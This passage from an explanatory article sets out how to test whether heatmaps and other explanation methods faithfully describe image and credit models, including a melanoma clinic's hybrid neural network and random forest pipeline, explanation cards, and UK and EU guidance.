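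Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, and at 77% accuracy the network could still have relied on something else in some images. For this reason, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends reporting the accuracy in such tests. It also describes a more direct alternative, the white box check, which applies the explanation method to a model whose reasoning is already known. For example, a lender could run its explanation software on a three-line rule before relying on it for a 500-tree model.

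In 2021, Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues published a way to plant features in existing data. They reassign the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them, then add a mark or word that does. A model that predicts the new labels well must be using that mark or word. Using this method, they found deficiencies in heatmaps for images and in attention weights for text.

At the clinic, a test that uses a planted feature could wrongly pass. Suppose an engineer adds a blue dot to every melanoma photograph and retrains both the auxiliary network and the forest. Both will probably learn to use the dot, so the heatmap will highlight it and appear to explain the forest. To check whether the heatmap depends on the forest, she should retrain only the forest on the marked photographs. If the forest now depends on the dot but the heatmap does not change, the heatmap does not explain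 the forest.

### Comparing the map with the whole system

Testing the whole system by occlusion does not require retraining. The engineer hides parts of the input and compares the resulting changes in the diagnosis with the heatmap. The invented figures below show why the choice of system matters.

| Patch | Heat | Fall in the auxiliary network's probability | Fall in the forest's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
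| A | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The heat has a rank correlation of 1 with the auxiliary network's changes and −0.8 with the forest's changes. A paper that reported only the first figure could truthfully describe its heatmap as faithful, but only to the auxiliary network, which makes no diagnoses.

The way patches are removed can decide the result of a test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the study of breast scans, measured how confident a vision transformer remained as patches were removed in order of heat, with lower scores being better. When the patches were replaced with an extreme black value, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the map looked almost useless. With attention masking, which excludes the patches from the transformer's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order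 scored 0.512. The researchers attribute the small gap with black patches to the altered images being unlike any in the data.

Attention masking suits a transformer that makes the decision by itself. In a hybrid pipeline that also uses hand-crafted features, masking would hide a patch from the network but not from the code that computes those features, so the engineer has to alter the photograph itself. One option is to blur the patch, and it is sensible to repeat the test with another kind of replacement.

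| Test | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising the explained network | A map that ignores the network's weights | A map of the wrong model, or a noisy map |
| Training the explained network on shuffled labels | A map that ignores what the network learned | A map of the wrong model |
| Planting a feature and retraining everything | A map that leaves out evidence the model must use | An auxiliary network that learned the same feature |
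| Retraining only the deciding component | A map with no connection to the decision | A connected map that is still unfaithful |
| Occluding the whole system | A map of the wrong model, or important omissions | Evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image |

### Four systems

The table applies the design checks to four common systems. "Coverage" means that the quantities belong to the system that makes the decision and include what that system uses.

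| System | Quantities | Positions | Coverage | Verdict | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image classifier | Feature maps and gradients, no attention weights | Match, coarsely | Yes | Grad-CAM applies, attention maps do not | Grad-CAM after checking the final layers, or HiResCAM |
| Vision transformer | Attention weights, gradients and tokens | Match approximately, less so with depth | Partial for raw attention | Both apply with conditions | A fully specified method that uses the target score |
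| Convolutional network feeding a random forest | Only in the network | Match within the network | No | Neither explains the diagnosis | Occlusion of the whole system, with TreeSHAP for the forest's inputs |
| Boosted trees on credit data | None | No grid | No | Neither applies | TreeSHAP, or a counterfactual explanation |

For the convolutional classifier, the engineer still needs to check the network's final layers, because they determine whether Grad-CAM or HiResCAM is exact. If neither is exact, the engineer should rely more on the tests.

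For the vision transformer, the choice between Grad-CAM and raw attention depends largely on whether the question concerns a particular class. In the breast scan study, Grad-CAM's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.336 for maps of a single class. Averaging its maps over all classes, using absolute gradients, raised the score to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for raw attention from the last layer. Grad-CAM's advantage there seems to come largely from information about the class. The transformer was right in only 57% of test cases, and the study used one model and one data set, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

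The clinic needs two explanations for the pipeline with a forest if it wants both a picture and an account of the hand-made measurements. For credit, a counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would get a different decision. It is more useful than TreeSHAP to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

### What to report

A reader can repeat these checks only if a paper describes its method in enough detail. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall et al.) sets out six requirements for transformer heatmaps. The right-hand column shows how an engineer might meet them for the last layer of ViT-B/16.

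| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantity that replaces the feature maps | Tokens after the first normalisation in layer 12 |
| How it maps back to the image | Classification token removed, 196 patches placed in a 14 by 14 grid |
| The target of the gradient | The score for "terrier" before softmax |
| How values are combined | Gradients averaged over patches, weighted channels added, negative results set to zero |
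| The treatment of layers and heads | One layer, no separate weighting of heads |
| Why the quantity suits the claim | Each value belongs to a patch position, but 11 rounds of attention have already mixed the patches |

Wall and colleagues add that, for a transformer, it is not enough to cite the original Grad-CAM paper or link to software that leaves these choices unexplained. Reviewers should ask for the missing details, especially when a medical paper uses the maps as evidence that a model is reliable.

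In 2020, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed *Explainability Fact Sheets*, which can describe any explanation method's functional and operational properties, usability, safety and validation. The functional part includes the method's assumptions and the types of model and feature it works with. From that part of a sheet for Grad-CAM, an engineer would learn that the method does not apply to a random forest.

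A fact sheet describes a method before anyone applies it, so it cannot contain warnings about a particular user's result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a card to each individual explanation, stating in ordinary language which conclusions it supports.

In one example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 won't reduce her chances. With a complicated model such as a random forest, either assumption can be false, and she cannot tell from the explanation.

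For a decision tree trained on German credit data, Günther and colleagues wrote a card that advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The card says this advice also holds for larger amounts, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The provider has to work out these limits from the model, so the provider rather than the applicant is responsible for preventing misreadings.

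Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tables of data, and they mention saliency cards, which Angie Boggust and colleagues proposed in 2023, as a similar tool for images. The same principle would still improve the clinic's screen. A caption could read: "The coloured area shows where a separate network found signs of melanoma. It does not show why the system made this diagnosis." If the clinic hesitated to print this caption, it would have a good reason to remove the heatmap.

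### Official guidance

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020, is probably the most detailed official attempt to match explanation techniques to models. One annex lists common types of model, from linear regression to neural networks, with their typical uses and how easy they are to interpret, and rates random forests and neural networks as very hard. Another annex, on supplementary explanation methods, presents gradient-based sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation as tools for neural networks, and describes LIME and SHAP for opaque models more generally.

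The ICO's guidance is not a statutory code, and it predates most of the research on transformer heatmaps. The ICO placed much of its AI guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so organisations should check the current version before relying on it. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations, but does not prescribe a technique. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help providers meet such duties.

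Guidance organised by model type is least helpful for hybrid pipelines. The clinic's system uses both a neural network and a random forest, so an engineer who looked up only neural networks would find methods that do not explain the diagnosis.
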